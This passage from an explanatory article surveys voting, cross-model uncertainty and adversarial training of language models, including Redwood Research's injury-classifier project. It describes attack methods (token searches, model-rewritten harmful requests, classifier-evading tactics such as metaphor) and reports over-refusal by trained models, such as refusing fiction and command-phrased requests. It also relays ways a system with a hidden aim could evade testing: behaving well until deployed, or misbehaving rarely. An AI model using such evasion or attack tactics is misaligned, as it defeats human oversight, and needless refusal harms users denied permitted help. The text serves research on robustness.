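| 4 of 5 | 27.3% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 5.5% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

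An operator can't tell from the votes alone which of the two questions the system is answering. With a stricter rule, the system answers the deceptive question less often, but when it does answer, it is even more likely to be wrong.

Stricter voting raised trust in tests by Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues, who had Llama 3 models extract three findings from 500 heart ultrasound reports. Trust rose from 94% to 98% for the heart's pumping strength, from 85% to 94% for narrowing of the mitral valve, and from 70% to 93% for leakage through it. On multiplication problems, it rose from 61% to 88%. The team describes the drop in questions answered as relatively modest. Even under the strictest rules, 7% of the answers about valve leakage and 12% of the multiplication answers were still wrong.

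Unanimous errors can be much more common on harder questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled a small open model eight times on medical exam questions. On MedQA, all eight answers matched for 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, which has expert-level questions, all eight matched for 29%, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Such errors reach the user with no warning. The paper cites a randomized trial in which mistaken suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points.

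Newer models also repeat wrong answers. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports tests of twelve models on 1,700 questions with the answer options in different orders. Each model gave the same wrong answer in every order on 12.1% to 27.0% of the questions. GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer in every order on 80.9% of the questions, but only 78.5% of those answers were right.

Some "errors" that all the models share may be mistakes in the answer key. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), all usable answers from three models agreed with each other but not with the key on 134 of 1,500 questions about images. The paper treats these questions only as candidates for correction, because models often share mistakes. When two of its models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% expected by chance.

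### Using different models as a warning

Comparing different models can expose a mistake that one model keeps repeating. The MIT-led study *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) scores how similar answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. A model's inconsistency is one minus the average similarity among its own answers. Its total uncertainty is one minus the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. Subtracting inconsistency from total uncertainty gives the uncertainty that repeated sampling of one model misses.

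Suppose a model's own answers have an average similarity of 0.95. Its inconsistency is only 0.05, so it appears confident. If its answers have a similarity of 0.40 to those of other models, total uncertainty is 0.60, which is a clear warning. But if the other models make the same mistake and the similarity is 0.95, total uncertainty is only 0.05 and gives no warning.

The team tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, comparing ten samples from one model with two from each of the five. On every task, total uncertainty was better on average at ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. On short factual questions, the chance that a wrong answer from GPT-4o scored as more uncertain than a right one rose from 59% to 70%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose only from 53% to 58%. Random scores would give 50%. Lead author Kimia Hamidieh says in MIT EECS's *A better method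 for identifying overconfident large language models* that simply taking models from different companies worked better than more complex approaches.

The gains in accuracy among the remaining answers were smaller than the gains in ranking. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, declining the fifth of questions with the highest total uncertainty left 69.2% of the remaining answers correct, compared with 66.2% when using one model's inconsistency. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, total uncertainty did slightly worse at the same cutoff (73.0% against 75.0%) but better averaged over all cutoffs. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement between models can understate uncertainty when they share training data or biases.

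When different models rarely share mistakes, unanimity can still be strong evidence that their answer is right. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, combined one answer each from Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. On MATH-500, requiring three of the four to agree left 6% of the problems unanswered, and 98.5% of the answers given were right. Requiring all four to agree left 15% unanswered and raised accuracy to 99.5%.

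On GPQA's science questions, however, only 76.9% of the unanimous answers were right. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of the questions, which implies that they were unanimous on only about 13%. The panel scored 36.9% on GPQA overall, far below the 66% that Chen's models averaged on multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark. The setup may have lowered the panel's score, so the GPQA figures are less reliable than those for mathematics.

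Liu also gives a formula for how often a panel will agree on a wrong answer. If M models have average accuracy a and error correlation ρ, and each wrong model chooses the most tempting wrong answer with probability s, the rate is sᴹ times the chance that all M are wrong. Once j models have failed on a question, the chance that the next one also fails is

((1 − a)c + j)/(c + j), where c = 1/ρ − 1.

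If three models have a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.4, the first fails on 20% of questions. When it fails, the second also fails 52% of the time, and when both fail, the third fails 66% of the time. All three therefore fail on 6.8% of questions. If s is 0.7, they give the same wrong answer on 2.3% of questions, compared with 0.3% if their errors were independent.

### Challenging a unanimous answer

A system can also look for evidence against an answer on which every sample agrees. After finding the unanimous errors on MedQA, Wang and colleagues had the model search for documents supporting other options and then answer again eight times. Across three medical benchmarks, the new majority vote rejected 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The second vote therefore provides some information that the first does not, but it kept at least 73% of the wrong answers.

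The team combined this challenge with a measure of whether the eight written justifications supported one another, then used questions with known answers to set a cutoff intended to keep the error rate below 15%. On MedQA, the system answered 55% of the questions with unanimous votes, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 13.4% when it answered all the unanimous questions.

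## How does adversarial training work on a language model?

Unlike voting and abstention, adversarial training changes the model itself. It alternates between searching for inputs on which the model fails and updating the model's parameters.

### The min-max objective

Researchers combine the two steps in one formula, which became standard in work on image classifiers:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

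Here x is an input, y is the right answer, and f_θ is the model with parameters θ. The loss L is a number that rises as the model's output gets worse. The perturbation δ is a change to the input, and T(x) is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum gives the allowed change with the highest loss. The outer minimum gives the parameters that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible. If no change is allowed, the formula describes ordinary training.

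In practice, training only approximates both parts. The search takes a few small steps, each along the gradient, the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a step leaves the allowed set, the search moves back to the nearest allowed point. Training then makes one small update to the parameters and repeats the search, because the updated model may have a different worst case.

A very small classifier illustrates one round of this. It represents each text by two numbers, multiplies them by the weights 2 and −1, adds the results, and flags the text as harmful if the score is above zero. A harmful text at (1, 1) scores 1, so the classifier flags it. If the search can change each number by up to 0.5, the worst change lowers the first number, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative one. The text moves to (0.5, 1.5) and scores −0.5, so it passes as harmless.

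For the update, the classifier turns the score s into a probability of harm, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which is 0.378 at the perturbed point. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. With a step size of 1, the update adds (1 − 0.378) × (0.5, 1.5), or about (0.31, 0.93), to the weights, which become 2.31 and −0.07. The perturbed text now scores 1.06. Because the weights have kept their signs, the same change is still the worst one, so no allowed change can make the classifier miss this text.

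The update also makes the classifier mistakenly flag a harmless text at (0.5, 2), whose score rises from −1 to 1.02. Adding a second loss term for harmless examples can reduce this problem. If the same update also includes this text, labeled as harmless, the weights become 2.18 and −0.60, and all the scores have the right sign.

| Score (above zero means "harmful") | Harmful text | Harmful text after the worst change | Harmless text |
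|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| After an update on the worst case only | 2.24 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| After an update that includes the harmless text | 1.57 | 0.18 | −0.12 |

The second term preserves the classification of the harmless text but leaves a much smaller margin on the harmful text. Adversarial training on full-sized models involves the same tradeoff.

### Why text is harder than images

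A program can make a pixel very slightly brighter, but it can't change a word by such a small amount. The search can use the gradient to choose which tokens to replace, but it still has to run the model on each candidate to measure the effect. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 ways to fill 20 positions.

Researchers also have no agreed measure of a small change to a text. Work on images often limits each pixel to a change of 8 on a scale of 255, which a person would hardly notice and which shouldn't change the right answer. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. The deeper difference, according to *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is that a developer wants a chatbot never to give harmful instructions, whatever the input, so an attacker has no reason to stay close to any particular text. Researchers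 therefore usually allow attackers to write anything, and training can cover only a small part of the possible attacks.

Finally, adversarial training needs a way to judge whether an output is a failure. An image classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Most projects use another language model as the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with 6,642 human labels of responses to attacks and found them only slightly better than chance on average. This was a hard test, because another automatic judge had already marked all of these responses as harmful. A weak judge affects training as well as measurement, because a search that uses the judge's score can end up collecting inputs whose outputs the judge wrongly marks as harmful.

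### Searching over whole inputs

The most direct approach is to have people or models write complete inputs. The first high-stakes trial relied on people, whose time is expensive, but a model can write many more inputs.

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to rewrite harmful requests so that a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, would comply. It then trained the second model, the defender, in two stages. The first stage rewarded the defender for refusing about 800 plainly harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that had succeeded. The defender went from refusing none of these rewrites to refusing 48%. The second stage sampled several responses to each rewrite and trained the defender on its own best refusals, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests. These ordinary examples have the same purpose as the harmless text in the small classifier.

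The team scored responses from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. Over five kinds of attack the defender had not trained on, the average score fell from 0.479 for the original model to 0.272, a reduction of 43%. Repeating the cycle brought the reduction to 76% by the third round. The search takes a lot of computation because the rewriting model must also be trained, and each candidate requires a full response from the defender and an evaluation by a judge.

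A program can also search over tokens directly. R2D2, a method from early 2024, looks for strings of extra tokens that make a harmful reply more likely, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues calculated in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) that finding one such string takes 2,565 forward passes, in which the model processes an input, and five backward passes, which compute gradients. One update took 1,568 seconds on a single graphics processor, so the full run of 2,000 updates would take 36 days.

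### Searching over word embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues proposed continuous adversarial training (CAT) to address this problem. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so a search can follow the gradient as it would with an image.

Each training example is a harmful request with a safe reply and a harmful one. Over ten steps, the search shifts the embeddings of the request to make the harmful reply more likely. It keeps each shift within a limit, which for one model was 7.5% of the average size of an embedding. The update then lowers the sum of three terms:

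−log P(safe reply | shifted request) + log P(harmful reply | shifted request) − log P(good answer | ordinary request).

Lowering the first term makes the safe reply more likely, and lowering the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third keeps the model useful for ordinary requests, and seven of every eight training examples were ordinary conversations. The second term can fall without limit, and in early experiments it tended to dominate until models stopped answering ordinary requests. The team therefore set a cutoff beyond which lowering that term brought almost no benefit.

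Each CAT update took 3.2 seconds, so a full run of 780 updates would take about 42 minutes. Over all of training, CAT needed about 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2. A small part of that difference comes from R2D2's batches, which were four times as large.

Most shifted embeddings match no real word, so the model trains on inputs that no user could type. The training still helped the model resist attacks written in real text. The team tested Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 40 harmful requests. CAT lowered the success rates of three kinds of automated attack from 60%–87.5% to 0%–10%. A model trained with R2D2 resisted two of the attacks completely, but the third still succeeded on 40% or 60% of the requests (the paper gives both figures). CAT also lowered Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that a model grades out of 10, from 7.28 to 5.51.

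The improvement came from the search itself. The team trained Google's small Gemma model with CAPO, a variant of CAT that needs no ordinary conversations because it penalizes the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. Training without any search lowered one attack's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, while training with a one-step search lowered it by 62.5 points.

### Searching over hidden activations

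A model passes embeddings through dozens of layers, and each layer produces a new set of numbers called activations. Latent adversarial training perturbs these activations instead of the input. If f is the layers before the perturbation and g is the layers after it, the loss in the min-max formula becomes L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) brought the method to large language models. Later layers represent a text more abstractly, so a failure that is hard to trigger with words may be easy to trigger by perturbing the model's internal states. Some of these perturbed states could never arise from a real input, which the team saw as an advantage because training on them might also prevent failures that nobody has found.

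This first version took ordinary examples of good behavior, perturbed the activations to raise the loss, and trained the model to behave well anyway. It did not target any particular bad output, and it had no separate term for usefulness because all the examples were ordinary ones. The gain was large for images but small for text. On a classifier for passages that describe injuries, the team measured the tradeoff between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on adversarial examples written by people. Perturbing the third of 24 layers improved this tradeoff only about 1% more than perturbing the embeddings did.

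Results also depended heavily on the layer, and the team found no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation. In some experiments, they first planted a hidden fault in a language model, so that a certain keyword made it produce nonsense. Some settings of latent training, embedding-space training and even random perturbations made the fault more persistent.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, searched for perturbations that would elicit specific harmful replies, as CAT does. They perturbed the embeddings and four layers spread through the model. To keep Llama-3-8B useful, they penalized it for departing from the original model's predictions on ordinary conversations.

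| Llama-3-8B | Average success of six attacks | General knowledge (MMLU) | Ordinary requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Trained to refuse, without a search | 6.0% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Trained with embedding and latent searches | 1.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

Plain refusal training accounts for most of the reduction from 19.6%. The searches removed about 70% of the successful attacks that remained, but they took nine times the computation and lowered the general knowledge score by 2.6 points. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the latent and embedding searches. The true success rates may be lower in every row, because the team estimated that, in some cases, most of the responses the automatic judge counted as successful attacks were misclassified.

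On an older Llama model, the method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times less processor time. Processor time is a better guide to what a developer would save, so counting passes seems to exaggerate the advantage of these methods.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies latent adversarial training to personality statements, training a model to keep rejecting undesirable ones while the perturbation pushes it to agree. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that an eight-step adversarial search takes about two-thirds of the training computation. They ran the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in certain layers removed, and updated only a small add-on instead of the whole model. These changes reduced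 the computation per update by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. They studied only classifiers.

An alternative that uses less compute skips the search and penalizes the model for being too sensitive to small changes in its embeddings. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), this can be less effective against deliberate attacks.

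### Giving harder examples more weight

CAT and its relatives average the loss over all the examples in a batch. If a model already handles most of them well, the few on which it still fails have little influence on the update. WARDEN, which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, gives those examples more weight. It runs the same search as the method it builds on, then replaces the average loss with

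λε + τ × log(average of exp(L_i/τ)), where τ = λ + κ.

L_i is the loss on example i after the search. ε limits how far the weights may depart from equal weights, κ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable, and λ adjusts during training. The update is the same as if each example had a weight proportional to exp(L_i/τ). Suppose three examples in a batch of four have a loss of 1 and the fourth has a loss of 3. An ordinary average gives each a weight of 25%. With τ = 10, the fourth example gets 29%, and with τ = 2, it gets 48%.

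The most effective version on most models recalculates λ for every batch. This adds little computation, because it adjusts a single number after the computationally intensive search has finished. WARDEN leaves the loss term for ordinary conversations unchanged if the original method has one. Too much reweighting can weaken the defense. In a test on the Mistral model, attacks succeeded least often at an ε of about 0.1 and more often at larger values, perhaps because training concentrated on too few examples.

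The table shows the average success rate across four kinds of attack, including plain harmful requests. Before adversarial training, the averages were 86% for Zephyr, 85% for Mistral and 5% for Llama 3.

| Model and training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, CAPO | 22.6% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr, CAPO with WARDEN | 12.1% | 47.5% |
| Mistral, CAPO | 44.1% | 97.5% |
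| Mistral, CAPO with WARDEN | 20.6% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3, CAT | 6.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3, CAT with WARDEN, λ recalculated | 4.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3, CAT with WARDEN, λ learned gradually | 0% | 65.0% |

On Mistral, WARDEN cut successful attacks by more than half and added one refusal among 40 harmless requests. On Zephyr, it cut attacks by nearly as much but added 20 refusals. Zhang and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as comparable to that of the original methods, which is true of most of their results but clearly not of the Zephyr result. The attack tests also used only 40 harmful requests, so small differences between methods mean little. WARDEN only reweights failures that the search has already found, so it can't add any that the search missed.

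### Refusing harmless requests

The small classifier flagged a harmless text because its two numbers were close to those of the perturbed harmful one. Language models make similar mistakes, sometimes because of how a request is worded. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse commands. It answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands.

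Common benchmarks had not revealed the problem because researchers usually run them without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat. When Xhonneux and colleagues added this formatting to 5,700 questions from the MMLU exam, the original Zephyr refused none and the R2D2 model refused 308. The version of Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, although it had answered nearly all of the 40 harmless requests that the team wrote. CAT's advantage over R2D2 therefore looks much smaller on exam questions than on those requests.

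The choice of harmless requests matters just as much for CHASE. Its defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, which the paper's summary reports as a false refusal rate of 0%. But it answered only 44.4% of the 250 requests in XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. It answered 96% of the questions about the privacy of public figures, but only 8% of those about violence and similar subjects in games and fiction. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Markasserithodi and colleagues consider the refusals of fiction acceptable because many attacks disguise a harmful request as a story. A company that runs a customer-service agent might agree, but such refusals would make a novelist's writing assistant nearly useless.

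Developers can partly control this tradeoff. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the size of the allowed perturbation and the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. The results ranged from robust models that were no longer useful to slightly more capable ones that were easier to attack than the original.

Comparisons between models show no such pattern. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Refusals of harmless requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and the model with the highest rate still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. These models differ in their data, training and general ability, so a tradeoff could still exist within any one of them. But a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety, and some models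 have achieved low rates of both errors.

Training models to interpret ambiguous requests more carefully may reduce both. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to consider the unsafe readings of a request while it reasons, without letting them determine its final answer. The resulting model refused fewer harmless requests than one from an earlier reasoning-based method.

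## What did the first high-stakes trial of adversarial training find?

In 2021, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research tried to build a system that would write stories in which no character was ever injured. The injuries stood in for high-stakes failures, and the team hoped that adversarial training would push the failure rate far below what machine learning usually achieves. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) reported some success in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, but the team published a much less favorable assessment in September 2022.

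### The task and the filter

The system received three sentences from a story and had to add a fourth without introducing an injury. A generator with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on fan fiction, proposed a sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters estimated the probability that it contained an injury. If the estimate was above a cutoff, the system discarded the sentence and tried again, up to 100 times. A high-stakes failure was an injury that the classifier passed as safe, which is a false negative.

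An injury meant any new harm to a living person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or cut, including illness and death. A sentence also counted if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Nobody can write this rule as a program, so people had to label the examples. The team chose injuries because nonexperts could recognize them and a small model could learn the task reasonably well.

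The original classifier trained on 166,210 labeled passages, about 10% of which contained injuries. To find enough passages with injuries, the team searched for clues such as the word "sliced" near a sword but not near bread.

### Three rounds of attacks

In the first round, contractors wrote passages on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage if they believed it contained an injury and the classifier put the probability of an injury below 5%. In the second round, GPT-3 rewrote successful attacks with new names and details, and people labeled the results. In the third, contractors edited passages that already contained injuries, using a tool the team had built.

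The tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score. When the contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score, and the contractor judged which ones preserved the injury. In one demonstration, the classifier gave a score of 67% to a text in which a character expected to search through more than a hundred bodies. After 22 minutes of edits, the score was 0.26%, although the text still mentioned "a hundred mummified rotting bodies".

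The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far, removing enough ordinary passages to keep the total constant. Adversarial examples made up 11% of the final training set.

### What the strict cutoffs achieved

The team set the cutoffs as low as it could without making the stories noticeably worse. The classifiers rejected any sentence they gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. When people compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

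The next table shows how the classifiers did on 100,033 ordinary passages, 2,447 of which contained injuries. The last column estimates how many injuries would remain in the system's output after filtering.

| Classifier | Injuries missed | Harmless passages rejected | Injuries per 100,000 outputs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| After round one | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
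| After round two | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| After round three | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

Adversarial training produced no measurable improvement here, and two or three misses are too few to rank the classifiers. The large gain came from the original classifier, which was trained without adversarial examples. It cut the share of ordinary passages containing an injury from about 2.4% without a filter to about 0.003%, a factor of roughly 800.

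The classifiers may have changed in a way that the counts of missed passages don't show. Only one missed passage clearly involved an injury, with a remark implying that a character named Alex had died. The first three classifiers missed it and the last one caught it, but the last one also missed an ambiguous passage that the others had caught.

Such strict cutoffs are workable because a story can continue in many ways. Even so, a few prompts produced no acceptable sentence in 100 tries, including one about a janitor firing a paintball gun. Lead author Daniel Ziegler, interviewed by the podcast host Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, expected strict filtering to reduce usefulness more on tasks that leave less freedom. For example, a medical assistant that rejected a quarter of its correct answers would be much less useful.

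### How long it took to find a failure

The clearest benefit of adversarial training was that contractors needed about twice as long to fool the final classifier. The table gives the average time per successful attack, with 95% intervals.

| | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

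The tool offset most of this gain. Attackers without it had needed 20 minutes to fool the original classifier, and attackers with it needed only 26 minutes to fool the final one, which is very little protection for a system that must never fail.

Searching deliberately for failures was much cheaper than sampling at random. The team estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would require labeling about 30,000 outputs, at a cost of around $10,000. A contractor searching deliberately found one in thirteen minutes, which cost about $8.

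Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the attacks that had fooled the others. The final classifier caught most attacks aimed at earlier versions, and the attacks that fooled it usually fooled the earlier versions too. Training had therefore fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones.

The injuries that got past the final classifier also seemed milder. A researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier each had got past. The worst attack on the original revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst on the final classifier implied that a character's father was dead. But the difference was partly due to how the contractors searched. After about an hour with the same tool, a researcher got the final classifier to accept a sentence beginning "His heart exploded, and he died instantly". Finding a similar sentence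 about exploding eyes took about 40 minutes, and the classifier scored it 0.10%.

### The team's reassessment

By September 2022, the team had concluded that the project fell well short of its aim. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on randomly sampled text or eliminated blatant failures. The team also apologized for an earlier announcement that had overstated the results. Shlegeris, who worked on the project, blames the overstatement on pressure to look competent while Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff (*The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, by Shlegeris and Greenblatt).

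A follow-up test showed that the classifier had barely learned to recognize the injuries in the adversarial examples. The team gave it third-round examples that it had not trained on. Labelers had found injuries in about two-thirds of these, but the classifier gave more than 99% of them less than a 50% chance of containing one. Yet with the strict cutoff, it had missed very few injuries in examples of this kind. Both results make sense if training raised the scores past the 0.2% cutoff for rejection but left them below 50%.

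The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize signs of the attacks. Text edited word by word to lower a score often reads strangely. In the demonstration with the bodies, for example, one character ended up exclaiming "I Can't hardly process it." A classifier that learned to flag such prose, without learning anything more about injuries, would resist the same kind of attack but do no better on natural-sounding text. The flat results on ordinary passages are consistent with this, although the original classifier had missed only two, which left almost no room for improvement.

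### Why the results were weak

The team's first explanation was that most of the training examples were borderline. Contractors had to drive the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote injuries that were only faintly implied. In a typical example, a character who has just slit someone's throat tells a companion, "you made it look so damned easy yesterday", which implies an earlier killing without mentioning it. Labelers often disagreed with the contractors about such cases, and judged only 46% of the first-round training examples and 62% of the third-round ones to be injuries. The classifier had little chance to correct its blatant failures because it saw few blatant examples. The team thought it should have rewarded contractors for severity instead.

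The project made this worse by using the same broad definition of injury for training and testing, which left no safety margin. Ziegler told Filan that the team should have trained the classifier on a wide set that included doubtful injuries but tested it only on clear ones. Mistakes on doubtful cases would then not have counted as catastrophes.

The team also updated the classifier too rarely. They retrained it only once while contractors were collecting examples with the tool, so tactics that fooled it kept working. Surge AI, a company that supplied many of the contractors, describes two favorite tactics. One was to say that something had to happen to prevent an injury, and then that it didn't happen. The other was metaphor, such as "wine-colored wetness" for blood. More frequent retraining might have defeated these tactics early and forced the contractors to find others. Once the classifier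 could spot anything that looked like an attack, only natural-sounding failures would have gotten through, which were the ones it most needed to learn from.

The team did not regard the project as a clean negative result, because poor choices in the training process could explain the weak gains. It concluded only that robustness on a difficult task is hard to achieve in a project with many mistakes. That seems fair, but the explanations are untested. Correcting the mistakes would have required starting almost from scratch, and the team moved to simpler tasks that a program could check.

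### Failing from incapacity and failing from competence

The last explanation is that the project studied a failure from incapacity, in which the classifier passed injuries because it did not understand the text. Even a model that pursued the intended goal would make such mistakes. A failure from competence happens when a capable system pursues something its developers did not want. The team's example is an AI system that hacks the data center it runs in and shows its operators false readings, which a weak model could hardly do by accident.

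Failures from competence should be easier to train away in one respect. To catch every injury, the classifier would have to understand thousands of ways in which people get hurt, while a system that could hack its data center only has to refrain from doing so. But these failures may be much harder to find, because such a system might hide them, which the classifier did not do. In the interview with Filan, Ziegler described two ways in which a system with a hidden aim might escape detection. It could behave well until it saw clear signs that it was in real use, or misbehave at random, so rarely that testing would probably miss it. The time needed to fool the injury classifier is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to expose such a system.

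To study something closer to competent failure, the team proposed counting only vividly described injuries as failures and training the generator itself instead of a filter. A very weak generator would almost never describe an injury vividly, so most failures would come from models capable enough to learn to avoid them.

### What larger models would change

Larger models should misunderstand text less often. One reader gave GPT-3, a much larger model than the classifier, the passage about exploding eyes. It failed to find the injury when asked directly, but found it when told to go through the text step by step. The team replied that this success was unsurprising, since the attacker had built the passage to fool a different model. A fair test would have used the same tool to attack GPT-3. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better but to remain in "qualitatively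 the same situation", because even the best models of the time misunderstood much that people understand.

Larger models also learn more from each adversarial example, which addresses the classifier's failure to fit its training data. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, 2024) trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters against an automated attack that adds ten tokens to the end of a text. The larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of training to become equally robust, but they needed more computation. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

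However, size was probably only part of Redwood's problem. In the same study, even models far smaller than the injury classifier learned to resist more than 95% of attacks. The procedure added only 200 new attacks per round but retrained the model each time, as Redwood's team wished it had done. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the study's strings of ten odd tokens are much easier to recognize than Redwood's carefully edited stories.

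Larger models may also learn to recognize an attack by superficial signs. When Howe and colleagues changed the attack slightly, moving the added tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept less. When the tokens were moved all the way to the beginning, no model resisted reliably.

A larger model doesn't fix borderline training examples or infrequent updates, because people decide what to reward and when to retrain. Language models can now write many of the attacks, which makes frequent retraining easier, as the repeated cycles of CHASE illustrate. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that developers of later safety classifiers rely on model-written attacks much more than Redwood did. Shlegeris adds that Redwood's project had little influence on that work, and that the main difference between the two is Redwood's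 artificial definition of failure.

Greater capability could worsen the failures that come from competence. A more capable classifier would understand more injuries, but a more capable agent would be better at carrying out a harmful plan and at recognizing when it was being tested.

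## Does the protection extend to inputs that were not trained on?

Adversarial training corrects failures that a search has found, so its value depends on how far those corrections carry over to other inputs. The evidence differs for new attacks, simple rewordings and ordinary questions. New attacks are inputs built to cause a failure, using a method that the training did not include. Simple rewordings, such as a translation or a change of tense, take no special skill. Ordinary questions, such as a request for a date or a diagnosis, are not designed to mislead.

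### Covering more of the language

A model may refuse a harmful request disguised by a sophisticated attack, yet answer the same request when it is written in the past tense or in a less common language. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because training covers too few of the prompts that people could write.

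The min-max objective averages the worst-case loss over a fixed set of examples, which stand in for all the harmful exchanges that could occur in natural language. Training can fail because the search misses the worst perturbation of an example, or because the examples leave out whole regions of language. CAT and similar methods concentrate on the search, but shifting the embeddings of an English request doesn't turn it into a Swahili one, so training on English examples can still leave Swahili requests uncovered.

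The team's alternative, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to produce more varied examples. Unlike an ordinary language model, which writes from left to right, a diffusion language model can fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text. It can therefore hold a harmful reply fixed and generate prompts that might have led to it.

The team generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviors. It tried each prompt on the model it wanted to protect and, for each behavior, kept the 16 whose responses a judge model scored as most harmful. It then ran CAT on these 1,600 prompts, with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on ordinary conversations.

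Prompts that would naturally precede a harmful reply tend to work on many models, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Strings found by a token search usually exploit the quirks of one model. When the team built attacks against Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models, the diffusion prompts succeeded more often than the token strings.

The paper also proves a bound on the error that comes from using generated prompts in place of real ones. If the loss always lies between −M and M, the average worst-case loss over generated prompts differs from the average over real ones by at most

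2Mε.

Here ε is the distance between the distributions of generated and real prompts for a given harmful reply, averaged over replies. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With ε = 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 0.2M. However, the paper assumes a value of ε instead of measuring it, and the proof covers everything the diffusion model generates, not the 16 prompts in 1,000 that the team kept. The bound gives a reason to improve the generator, but no guarantee about the trained model.

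The team tested the models on 100 harmful requests with five kinds of attack: searching for token strings, having another model rewrite the request, garbling its text at random, simply repeating it up to 1,000 times, and using diffusion-generated prompts. Each request faced more than 3,000 attempts and counted as broken if any of them succeeded.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Most successful of the other four attacks | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Safe requests answered (XSTest) |
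|---|---|---|---|---|
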